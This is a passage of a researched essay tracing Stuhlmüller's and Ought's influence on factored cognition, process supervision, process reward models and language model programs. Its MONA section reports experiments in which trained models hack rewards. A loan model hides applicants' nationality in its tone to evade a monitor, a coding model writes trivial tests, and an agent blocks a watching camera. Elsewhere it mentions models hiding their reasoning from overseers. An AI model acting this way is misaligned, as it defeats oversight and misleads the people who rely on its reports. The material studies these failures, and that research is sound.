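# Andreas Stuhlmüller's influence on process supervision and compositional language-model systems

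## What Stuhlmüller proposed at Ought

Andreas Stuhlmüller is a researcher and company founder who works on AI tools for careful reasoning. He did his doctorate at MIT with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and also worked at Stanford with Noah Goodman, on cognitive science and probabilistic programming (writing statistical models as computer programs). He then co-founded Ought, a non-profit, and now runs Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. This outline comes from his own description in the Foresight Institute's profile *Andreas Stuhlmüller*.

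At Ought he argued for two connected ideas, factored cognition and process supervision. Factored cognition means splitting a large problem into small questions and giving each one to a person or model who sees little of the whole. Process supervision means training or checking a system on its individual reasoning steps, while outcome supervision, the usual practice in machine learning, uses only the final result. Both ideas belong to AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people intend. A program that plays Go can learn from wins and losses, but the result of a thirty-year forecast comes too late to be useful for training. A system trained on a quicker substitute measure may learn to raise that measure and neglect what people wanted.

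### Factored cognition

Stuhlmüller set out the first idea in a talk he gave several times in April and May 2018. He contrasted external supervision, which rewards a system for what it achieves, with internal supervision, which also looks at how it reasons. Nearly all machine learning had used external supervision. He worried that alignment depends on what a system's reasoning aims at, which training on results leaves unobserved.

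In his scheme, each person opens a workspace that contains a question. They can write notes on a scratchpad, ask sub-questions, or reply. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for someone else, who sees only that question. Each workspace has a budget that the person divides among the sub-questions, which limits how far the tree of workspaces can grow. Each person also has only a short time, 15 minutes in his example. The time limit matters because nobody stays long enough to build up a private understanding of the problem, so whatever the answer depends on has to be in the questions, notes and replies, where other people can inspect it and a machine can learn to imitate it.

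Plain text alone would severely limit this arrangement. For example, someone who asks why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car can't paste the novel into the question. Stuhlmüller therefore let messages contain pointers, which are references to large objects that the recipient can open or pass along unopened.

A question from a dataset in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) makes a small tree:

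- How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog?
  - What is the volume of an adult frog of this species?
  - What is the volume of one cell in such a frog?
  - Divide the frog's volume by the cell's volume.

Whoever gets the question about the cell doesn't need to know that anyone is counting cells. They could split the question again, for example by asking for a typical cell's diameter and then for the volume of a sphere of that diameter.

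Dividing the frog problem makes it easy. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case was a problem from the middle of a maths textbook. A reader normally reaches it after learning concepts from many simpler exercises. Strangers working for 15 minutes each lack that preparation, and he was not sure how to replace such slow learning. But he pointed out that a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, so if the method failed on some problem, it would be because nobody could compose the right procedure from short tasks.

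### What he took from Christiano

The plan for turning such trees into an AI system came from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and a member of Ought's board. He called it amplification, which means strengthening an agent by letting it delegate sub-questions to copies of itself. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate tasks to 100 fast copies of yourself. Then each copy gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. The question is what the whole group could and could not do.

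Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method. They write Amplify^H(X) for a human H who can consult several copies of a model X. H asks a sub-question, X answers it, and after a fixed number of such exchanges H answers the original question. X is then trained to predict the combined system's answers. As X improves, so does Amplify^H(X), which gives X better answers to learn from. If each person asks two sub-questions, n levels of plain delegation need a tree of roughly 2^n workspaces. Distillation, which trains a single fast model after each level, avoids the need to build the full tree.

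Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy problems. One was to apply a permutation σ many times. This task can be split by applying σ k times, then k more times to the result, because σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)). The model learned all five tasks with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that did the splitting, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human. The researchers wrote that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, which was the question Ought took on.

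Amplification also differs from process supervision because distillation discards the decomposition, and the trained model may solve the problem by quite different means. Stuhlmüller later added a note to his talk admitting that he had mixed up several things under "internal supervision". Only one of them, training a model to take steps that an expert would approve, is process supervision. The others include training it to reproduce the final answers of a large tree.

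### Experiments with people

From September to November 2018, volunteers tried to solve maths puzzles by relay. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, had suggested the game, and Ben Goldhaber ran it with help from Owain Evans, an Ought board member, and the Ought team. Goldhaber and Evans report in *solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers signed up. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical insight and a working program, and each would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. In the relay, each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before handing over to someone new. The volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One chain failed after 41 players, probably because nobody found a single faulty line of code in their ten minutes. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no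 clear next step, and on a few problems players spent their whole turn reading.

Goldhaber drew almost no conclusion about factored cognition from this. The choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each explain the failures, most players had little practice, and nobody rigorously compared the relay with solo work. The relay also passed the entire problem from one player to the next, whereas Stuhlmüller's scheme divides a problem into a tree of small questions that each make sense on their own.

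In March 2019, Ought's own experiments shifted from splitting up tasks to splitting up the checking of answers. Splitting up any interesting task had turned out to take enormous trees of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to say what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had the whole review; one gave an honest answer and the other a plausible false one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a new judge chose between two answers. The experts could lie about anything except quotations. By October the team had not shown that this method reliably picks out the honest answer. One tree went on for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 22 participants, and never produced an answer to the top-level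 question. The team had also hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played, but they mostly didn't, and staff took over inventing them.

Ought's next and cleanest test, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used 49 of Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for the claim from quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut it. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw the quotations for and against it. At depth 2, sub-claims linked the quotations to the claim, and different judges assessed different steps, each without seeing the others. At least four people judged each step, for a total of 2,722 judgments, and a single step that looked invalid was enough to reject the claim.

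| Depth of argument | Precision (accepted claims that were true) | Recall (true claims accepted) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Judging in pieces therefore beat guessing, but the team chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, separately for each depth, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Another plausible setting lowered the accuracy at depth 2 to 0.59. The most important comparison for factored cognition is between depth 2 and depth 1, because the hope is that many small steps can achieve more than a few. They differed by about two reviews out of 49, which Ought did not treat as a real difference. Ought employees who knew the study's purpose wrote both the claims and the arguments.

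One of the errors involved a false claim that a film's activists were high-school students. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had meant as an insult to adults. The claim's probability was above 0.6 given the quotations alone, but below 0.1 given the full text as well. The words that would have corrected the judge were scattered through the review, and a rebuttal was limited to 200 characters. Even a careful judge can make this kind of error, because the scheme deliberately withholds context that could show that a seemingly sound step is wrong.

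Ought planned to use deeper trees and longer texts. The researcher Wei Dai later commented on Evans's post announcing the results, asking what had happened to the experiments and what that implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition.

### Wentworth's objection

In August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided post comparing the tree of workspaces to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at factoring cognitive problems. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows contract law usually draft a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law. This remains true even though people have had centuries to fix the problem and could make plenty of money by doing so. Wentworth added that alignment would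 need the large majority of cognitive problems to factor well, so the approach fails if counterexamples are easy to find.

Some replies discussed why organisations fail. Wei Dai pointed to economic theories of the firm, which trace most inefficiency to members wanting different things, a problem that copies of one model would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal, and coordination was still a problem. He also expected bad messages to spread without bad intent, because if workers far down the tree occasionally produce persuasive falsehoods, the most persuasive ones travel furthest up.

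Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before the relay began that ten minutes would be too short, so its failure barely changed his view. He argued that a group of identical models can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, while a human organisation has to train each new member. Wentworth accepted that point and said it should play a larger part in the proposals. Christiano and colleagues had argued more modestly in 2018 that amplification doesn't need an efficient team, because the model has something to learn from if ten copies do even 10% better than one.

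The replies rest on advantages that Ought's volunteers never had, such as being identical and having unlimited practice together. The human experiments therefore can't settle the matter for either side. Two papers from 2026 are more useful because they let us consider whether a decomposition exists separately from whether a model can find it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition, much as Stuhlmüller had said in his talk. It also proves that a model that calls itself on sub-problems can work with exponentially less text in view at once than a model that works in a single pass. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) presents DOLORES, a system that splits up its tasks and beat rival set-ups in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the researchers removed the human-written examples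 of how to split a task, performance fell by 70% on average. They used open-weight models such as Qwen3-32B, which were well behind the strongest of 2026, and better models may need less help. Still, the result supports Wentworth's view that the difficulty lies in knowing where to split a problem.

### "Supervise Process, not Outcomes"

By 2022 language models could do many of the small tasks that Ought had once given to volunteers, and Ought was building Elicit from these models. That year Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who had joined as chief operating officer in 2019, published "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" on the Ought website. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, training adjusts every part of a system to raise a single final score. At the other, people understand what each part is for and judge it by how well it does that job. Similarly, engineers trusted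 the James Webb Space Telescope before launch because they knew its modules and the plan that joined them.

Most real systems fall somewhere between supervising process and supervising outcomes, and Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate this with question-answering. A developer can train one network to go straight from question to answer, or train separate models to write search queries, pull out relevant passages and summarise them, each on human demonstrations of that one task. WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model, is in the middle because it keeps the separate stages but learns to write whichever queries lead to highly rated answers.

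They give two reasons for preferring process supervision. First, some of the most important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy and alignment research, have no outcomes to train on, or none that arrive in time. AI that learns only from outcomes will therefore improve faster at persuasion and at holding people's attention, where feedback is quick. Second, they think process supervision is safer. A capable system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work, and process supervision has no such measure to corrupt.

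The safety argument holds only as far as people can judge steps correctly. At one setting in the film-review experiments, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. In a public Q&A in August 2022, Ought staff conceded that they did not expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely, but they thought even a small reduction would help.

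At the end of the essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun expected both outcome-based and process-based systems to entrench themselves. A developer who starts with a sensible set of parts can nearly always improve the final score by training them all together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings and the change is hard to reverse. In a process-based system, one component might propose a change that would raise the score, and another might reject it because it would blur the roles of the parts. They admitted that this pull towards process-based systems looked much narrower. Ought wrote more bluntly in a summary the same year that lock-in "applies much more to outcome-based systems". In both vision and language processing, end-to-end training had replaced the early structured systems. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was uncertain which kind of system would win overall.

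Ivan Vendrov did not believe in the defence. In a comment on the essay, he asked why the people who maintain a system would give it a rule against blurring roles, when anyone deploying it would face strong pressure to optimise end to end for the final measure. He thought process might instead win where modular systems cost less, which has little to do with safety. A robot arm built from a general-purpose vision network and a general-purpose action network may cost far less than one trained from scratch, because many buyers share the cost of each part. Another commenter replied that maintainers have their own reason to care about process, since a system trained only on results may misbehave when conditions change.

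### What counts as influence

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that the essay contained "almost no new ideas" and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. That makes influence hard to trace, because the idea in a later paper on supervising steps may have come directly from Christiano or been developed independently of this group.

A claim of documented influence therefore needs a record: a citation of Ought's work, an acknowledgement, a shared author, or a period of employment at Ought. The 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* meets this test because it names Ought's factored cognition project as earlier work of the same kind. Such a record proves only contact, and showing how much the contact mattered requires further evidence. If a system splits a task into sub-questions or scores each step of a solution, but no such record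 connects it to Ought, the similarity counts only as resemblance, however close it is.

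## From supervising reasoning steps to process reward models

Two papers on training language models to reason, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, cite Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay. These citations are the best evidence that the essay reached researchers who train models.

In November 2022, seven months after the essay, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They wrote that the distinction had already appeared in informal discussion and in blog posts, for which they cited Stuhlmüller and Byun. They also cited the essay for the worry that a model trained only on results may adopt strategies that people find hard to understand.

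But ideas had also travelled the other way. Stuhlmüller and Byun had credited Jonathan Uesato, the paper's first author, in their essay, and in the acknowledgements on Ought's website they thank him for discussions and comments on a draft. Two years earlier, he had co-written work on training agents with feedback that doesn't depend directly on outcomes. He and his DeepMind colleagues later called this a particularly pure version of process-based feedback. The citation therefore documents contact between Ought and DeepMind, but it can't show that DeepMind got the idea from Ought. The essay did give the DeepMind researchers a public statement of the distinction to cite.

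*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), cites the essay once, to support the claim that process supervision is inherently safer because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of treating a good result as a sign of it. Lightman and colleagues based their method on the work of Uesato and colleagues, and thanked Uesato for feedback. Ought's documented influence on the paper is limited to its motivation.

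Both teams also needed models that write out their reasoning, a technique that came from elsewhere. Lightman and colleagues credit Nye and colleagues, who had models use a "scratchpad" for intermediate computation in 2021, and Wei and colleagues, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A supervisor can inspect it, but the developer still has to decide what to reward. Every model in the DeepMind comparison wrote out its steps, including those trained only on final answers.

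### How a reward model grades reasoning

Both teams trained reward models, which score another model's work. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to predict whether each step is correct. Both can be trained on the same large set of solutions written by a language model, but with different labels.

For an ORM, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives every step the same label. For a PRM, a person reads the solution and marks the first serious mistake. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to look for a step that states something false or must be undone to reach the right solution. The steps before the mistake are labeled correct, and the mistake and all later steps are labeled incorrect.

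One problem in OpenAI's labelling software asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose a model slips when it multiplies out the bracket:

| Step | ORM label | PRM label |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | incorrect | correct |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) | incorrect | correct |
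| 5x = 6x − 7 | incorrect | incorrect |
| x = 7 | incorrect | incorrect |

The PRM's labels show where the solution went wrong, which an ORM must learn from many failed and successful solutions. In DeepMind's version, both kinds of reward model are language models trained to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and the probability of "correct" is the score.

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the best score. Lightman and colleagues took an ORM's score at the end of the solution. With a PRM they multiplied the scores of all the steps, which gives the estimated probability that every step is right. If four steps score 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, the solution scores

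0.99 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.97 ≈ 0.36.

A rival solution whose four steps each score 0.90 gets 0.66 and ranks higher, although three of its steps have lower scores. One doubtful step can be enough to reject a solution, as it could be for a claim in Ought's film-review experiment. Multiplying the scores also penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give only 0.60.

Uesato and colleagues combined scores with voting. They generated 96 solutions to each problem, added up the scores of the solutions that reached each final answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. Then they picked the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

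### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. For their most outcome-based method, they had a model write solutions, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. For their most process-based method, they trained the same model on solutions written by people. They measured two things: how often the final answer was wrong, and the trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Without a reward model, the results were:

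| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| On final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two methods reached the right answer about equally often, and outcome supervision needed far less human input, with one to four tokens (pieces of words) per question against hundreds for a written solution. But it produced more bad reasoning. One model trained on final answers was asked how many face masks someone uses in two days. Its answer, 12, was correct, so an automatic check of the answer would pass the solution even though one step stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

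The trace error rates are rough estimates, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did. The same range for the 11.4% is 4.8% to 18.0%.

Adding a reward model to choose among solutions narrowed the difference in results between the two kinds of labels. For the model trained on human-written solutions, an ORM cut the trace error to 4.4% and a PRM cut it to 3.5%. The ORM did almost as well even though its labels came only from final answers. Its judgements agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it is easier for an ORM to learn to recognise sound steps than to work out the answer internally.

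They warned that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant can get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. If so, maths makes outcome supervision look safer than it would be elsewhere.

### Why OpenAI found a larger benefit

Lightman and colleagues used models fine-tuned from GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of problems drawn from mathematics competitions. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and released the data as PRM800K. To make the labels more useful, they mostly showed people solutions that their current best PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, which meant the PRM had misjudged at least one step in each.

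The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when it used the resulting PRM to choose among many attempts. The PRM clearly beat both an ORM and a simple vote among the answers, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths, it got 72.9% correct, against 63.8% for the ORM.

This comparison wasn't quite fair, since the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The team therefore ran a second experiment, in which they trained smaller reward models on the same solutions and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. But the large PRM had itself been trained with process supervision, so the result depends on how well it imitates human labellers.

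Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Since the safer method had performed better here, Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", which could encourage developers to adopt it. They added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside maths. They used the PRM to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them, so they didn't test what happens when a model learns to score well with a step-by-step grader.

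Lightman and colleagues attribute the small difference DeepMind saw in final answers mainly to the amount of step-level data. DeepMind trained its PRM on fewer than 10,000 labelled steps, and in OpenAI's own experiments a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. OpenAI's harder problems probably mattered too. When most attempts contain an error, an ORM learns very little from another failed attempt, while the location of the error is still informative.

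Lightman and colleagues also summarised the earlier work as showing that process supervision got the same results with less data, whereas DeepMind found that outcome supervision needs fewer labels. These statements are compatible because the first refers to the number of labelled solutions and the second to the amount of human labelling. DeepMind's PRM used 1,560 labelled solutions, while its ORMs used 96 for every training problem. A program can label the ORMs' solutions with almost no human effort, but a person has to read each of the PRM's 1,560. DeepMind also started its PRM from a trained ORM, so the PRM had already benefited from the automatic labels.

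### Two meanings of "process supervision"

In August 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed what he called process-based optimisation in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, which linked to the essay. In his proposal, an AI system has to produce a plan that looks good to people, and its reward depends on whether they approve of the plan, not on how well it later works. The system could still try to fool the person reading the plan, but it would gain nothing from tampering with the rest of the world.

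In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) realised only after a 7,000-word exchange of comments with Karnofsky that Karnofsky's version differs from what he took Stuhlmüller and Byun to mean. On his reading, they want to restrict opaque computation. Their essay supports this reading, since they hoped to "limit the amount of black-box compute" so that people know what each component is doing. Karnofsky's version has no such limit. A system could compute for five hours in a way that nobody can follow and then propose an email, as long as it had no access to the outside world during that time and the training signal came only from a judgement of the proposal.

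The essay also expresses part of Karnofsky's meaning. In one of its examples, an AI business adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, whereas an outcome-based adviser would learn from decisions that look good in hindsight. Karnofsky cites Ought's essay, but Byrnes reports that he got the idea mainly from Christiano.

A PRM need not satisfy either meaning. It grades the written steps, but much of the computation behind them stays hidden inside the network. If a developer trains a model on both the PRM's scores and final answers, training can still favor early steps for their effect on later rewards.

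### Rewarding steps without rewarding their consequences

Google DeepMind researchers later turned Karnofsky's meaning into a training method. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions its designers wouldn't want, such as weakening a test and then passing it. The senior author was Rohin Shah, who had defended factored cognition against Wentworth. The team cites a 2014 proposal by Christiano and the DeepMind paper on word problems, and thanks Uesato for conversations about process supervision. They don't cite the essay, so any influence from Ought here is indirect.

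Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action so as to maximise its reward now plus all its later rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops everything after the current step and maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can see the point of.

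The team compared the two methods in three artificial environments, with the same rewards for each step. In one, a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

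Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor almost never caught it. The model had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing an English teacher's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh teacher's identical finances. With MONA, the model scored about as high as is possible without using nationality.

The other environments gave similar results. Under ordinary training, a model that wrote tests and then code to pass them learned to write correct but trivial tests. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on hidden ones. In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera watching the hole and pushed in two boxes, but with MONA it didn't do this.

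These results matter for PRMs because the ordinary method also rewarded individual steps, and those rewards didn't prevent the hacking. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such training teaches a system to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward, which can make a bad process harder to detect.

MONA is easy to undermine. When the team based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of a model completed the task, the hidden signals about nationality came back. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as writing code that lists the expected test outputs. The researchers built the environments to provoke hacking, and they told the coding model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

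In a follow-up, *MONA Three Month Later* (2025), the team disclosed that in one loan experiment they had accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the model still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, in which case the monitor's penalty didn't cause the hiding.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes had assessed the same idea in 2023, before it was called MONA. He agreed that ignoring consequences during training solves one problem. If a system sometimes gains a little power or influence without anyone noticing, and does better at its task as a result, ordinary training will reinforce the habit.

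He thought a harder problem would remain. An auditor cares about the future, so a capable system has to form expectations about it to predict what the auditor will approve of. The system may then develop preferences about what happens after its next step. As long as those preferences help it please the auditor, training will strengthen them, and they could become dangerous in a situation unlike any in training. Karnofsky replied that this seemed noticeably less likely than trouble from directly rewarding unintended outcomes.

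Byrnes objected more strongly, concluding that a very advanced AI trained in this way might be unable to do anything significant. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from a thousand other equally sensible-sounding ones. Because the AI is rewarded for looking right to the auditor and not for moving the project forward, the auditor has to be able to pick out the useful proposal, which could mean redoing much of the project. Similarly, if the AI asks to buy a $225 laser-safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure.

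Byrnes's argument is compatible with the negative tax that OpenAI reported. He accepted that the tax might be zero or negative for 2023 systems, and anyone with the right training can check a step in a maths solution without knowing a project's history. He also assumed that future AI would learn somewhat like a human brain, and warned that his argument might not apply to language models.

Farquhar and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that MONA would make it difficult, if not impossible, to find something like AlphaGo's "Move 37", a move in a 2016 Go match that experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems. But they also point out that judging a plan is easier than making one, and they prove that MONA earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval scores correctly reflect how well that expert would do from each resulting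 position. The proof assumes a well-informed overseer, which Byrnes doubts anyone can supply. Their experiments don't settle this either, because the language-model tasks had only two steps, which left almost no project history for an overseer to miss.

### Training since 2025

Since 2025, developers have trained reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a maths problem or whether code passes its tests. This is outcome supervision, and Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected a strong pull towards it. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a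 model trained against a PRM learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing power. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used its own.

Other researchers have tried to score steps with fewer human labels. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), Wang and colleagues score a step by having a model complete the solution several times from that point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues rule out this feedback for MONA because it still comes from outcomes. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa and colleagues trained a PRM to write out a check of each step before scoring it. The model used only 1% of the labels in PRM800K but beat conventional PRMs trained on the full set.

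DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025). Its researchers trained a verifier to find flaws in written proofs and used the verifier's scores to reward a proof-writing model. Like Uesato and colleagues in 2022, they argued that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and they added that a proof often has no final answer to check. The verifier grades the proof as a whole, so it isn't strictly a PRM, but the reward does depend on the quality of the argument. Some developers, however, avoid rewarding a model's visible chain of thought at all, because the model may learn to hide unwanted reasoning and still act on it.

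## Language model programs and agent scaffolding

Developers can supervise a model's steps without training it on them by writing a language model program, which is ordinary code that makes several calls to a language model and combines the outputs. People choose the steps in advance and can read each result. Ought built Elicit this way, and its work on these programs brought Stuhlmüller's ideas closest to everyday software.

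### How a program finds a placebo

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that Ought wrote for Elicit. Stuhlmüller co-authored the paper and ran the first case study, in which a program had to read the report of a randomised controlled trial and work out whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was.

In Elicit's existing method, a small model ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and then text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, answered from the top paragraph alone. This often failed because the top paragraph was the wrong one. In a trial of vitamin C, the top paragraph only mentioned a placebo group, while another explained that the placebo was 5% dextrose in water.

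The new program reached its answer by two routes. On a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, it ran as follows:

1. The model compares paragraphs in pairs to find the ones that best show which groups the trial had. It lists two groups, azithromycin and placebo, describes each, and judges that one looks like a placebo. It also answers that participants could tell which group they were in, so the code records "unclear".
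2. The model reads each paragraph separately and answers whether the trial used a placebo, going by that paragraph. The code returns "no" if any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo. Otherwise a single "yes" is enough. Here the result is "yes".
3. The code combines the two routes. It returns "yes" if one route gives "yes" and the other doesn't contradict it.

The final answer was right, but the record of the run shows a mistake in the first route. According to the trial report, the placebo came in a bottle identical to the drug's, so participants could not have told them apart by the bottle.

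Splitting the work into separate calls also shows what an answer depended on. Reppert and colleagues point out that nobody can verify that a model needed its chain of thought to reach its answer. But if a second call receives the first call's output and nothing else from which it could solve the task, its answer has to depend on that output.

### Finding and fixing the step that fails

In autumn 2022, Ought released two aids for writing language model programs. One was the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial that starts with the simplest possible program and goes on to debate, searching long texts and checking reasoning steps. It also teaches recursive question-answering, which is essentially the 2018 tree of questions with a model in place of the volunteers.

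The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) records program runs, which may involve thousands of model calls. It shows each run as a tree of function calls and as a table that users can sort and filter. Users can also view any call in detail, including the exact prompt, which shows the text that the code inserted in a different colour. Developers can therefore trace a wrong answer back to the call that caused it.

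Reppert and colleagues used ICE in a five-step loop:

1. Write the simplest program that splits the task into parts a model can do.
2. Run it on examples for which people have already written the correct answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Find the step that failed.
5. Improve that step, for example by splitting it further or changing its prompt, and go back to step 2.

In the placebo task, the loop showed that all 14 misclassified trials did have a placebo, and that the original method had each time missed the clearest statement of it. Ought then tried the approach on two more tasks. One was to report adherence, meaning how well the participants in each group kept to the treatment. The other used QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing. Accuracy on test examples that the team had held back was:

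| Task | Answers tested | Elicit's original method | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER | 100 | 38% | 69% |

A keyword search did almost as well as the program in the first row, which looks like the program's best result. The search classified a trial as having no placebo if the report contained words such as "open-label", and otherwise as having one if the word "placebo" appeared. It got 94% right, only two trials fewer than the program. But it described the placebo correctly in just 10% of cases, because the first sentence to mention a placebo rarely explains what it was. The placebo descriptions are therefore better evidence for the program, though the gain from 25% to 65% amounts to eight trials.

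The traces also showed that nearly all the improvement in classification came from reading every paragraph. The steps that examined the trial's groups, which imitated how the researchers reasoned, added almost nothing. Whenever these steps tentatively identified a placebo, they also found that participants might be able to recognize it, and so returned "unclear".

For adherence, the largest problem was again finding the right text. Reppert and colleagues fixed it by measuring how readily the model would follow each paragraph with the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The score was

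exp[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens of that sentence. This is the typical probability per token, and a low score marks a paragraph that probably does contain the answer. The share of relevant paragraphs that the program found rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. Worked examples from experts, added to the prompt, brought it to 70%. The same program then gave the best result on QASPER, which suggests that it wasn't specific to medical trials.

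Adding steps did not always help. Accuracy on adherence fell from 61% to 54% when the model rechecked the selected paragraphs and discarded some, and it fell by the same amount when the model instead added missing context to each paragraph. The best programs were fairly shallow and mainly helped a model with a small context window use a long paper. Text-davinci-002 could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, so even the rival method of putting the paper straight into the prompt had to leave part of it out. Current models can read the whole paper, which removes much of the programs' advantage.

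These case studies also differ from the tasks for which Stuhlmüller and Byun had recommended process supervision, because the developers always had the right answers and used them to decide which steps to change. The results show that visible steps make a program easier to repair, but not that people can judge the steps when they don't know the answer. The team expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless someone built the infrastructure to support process supervision.

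### Contact with other toolmakers

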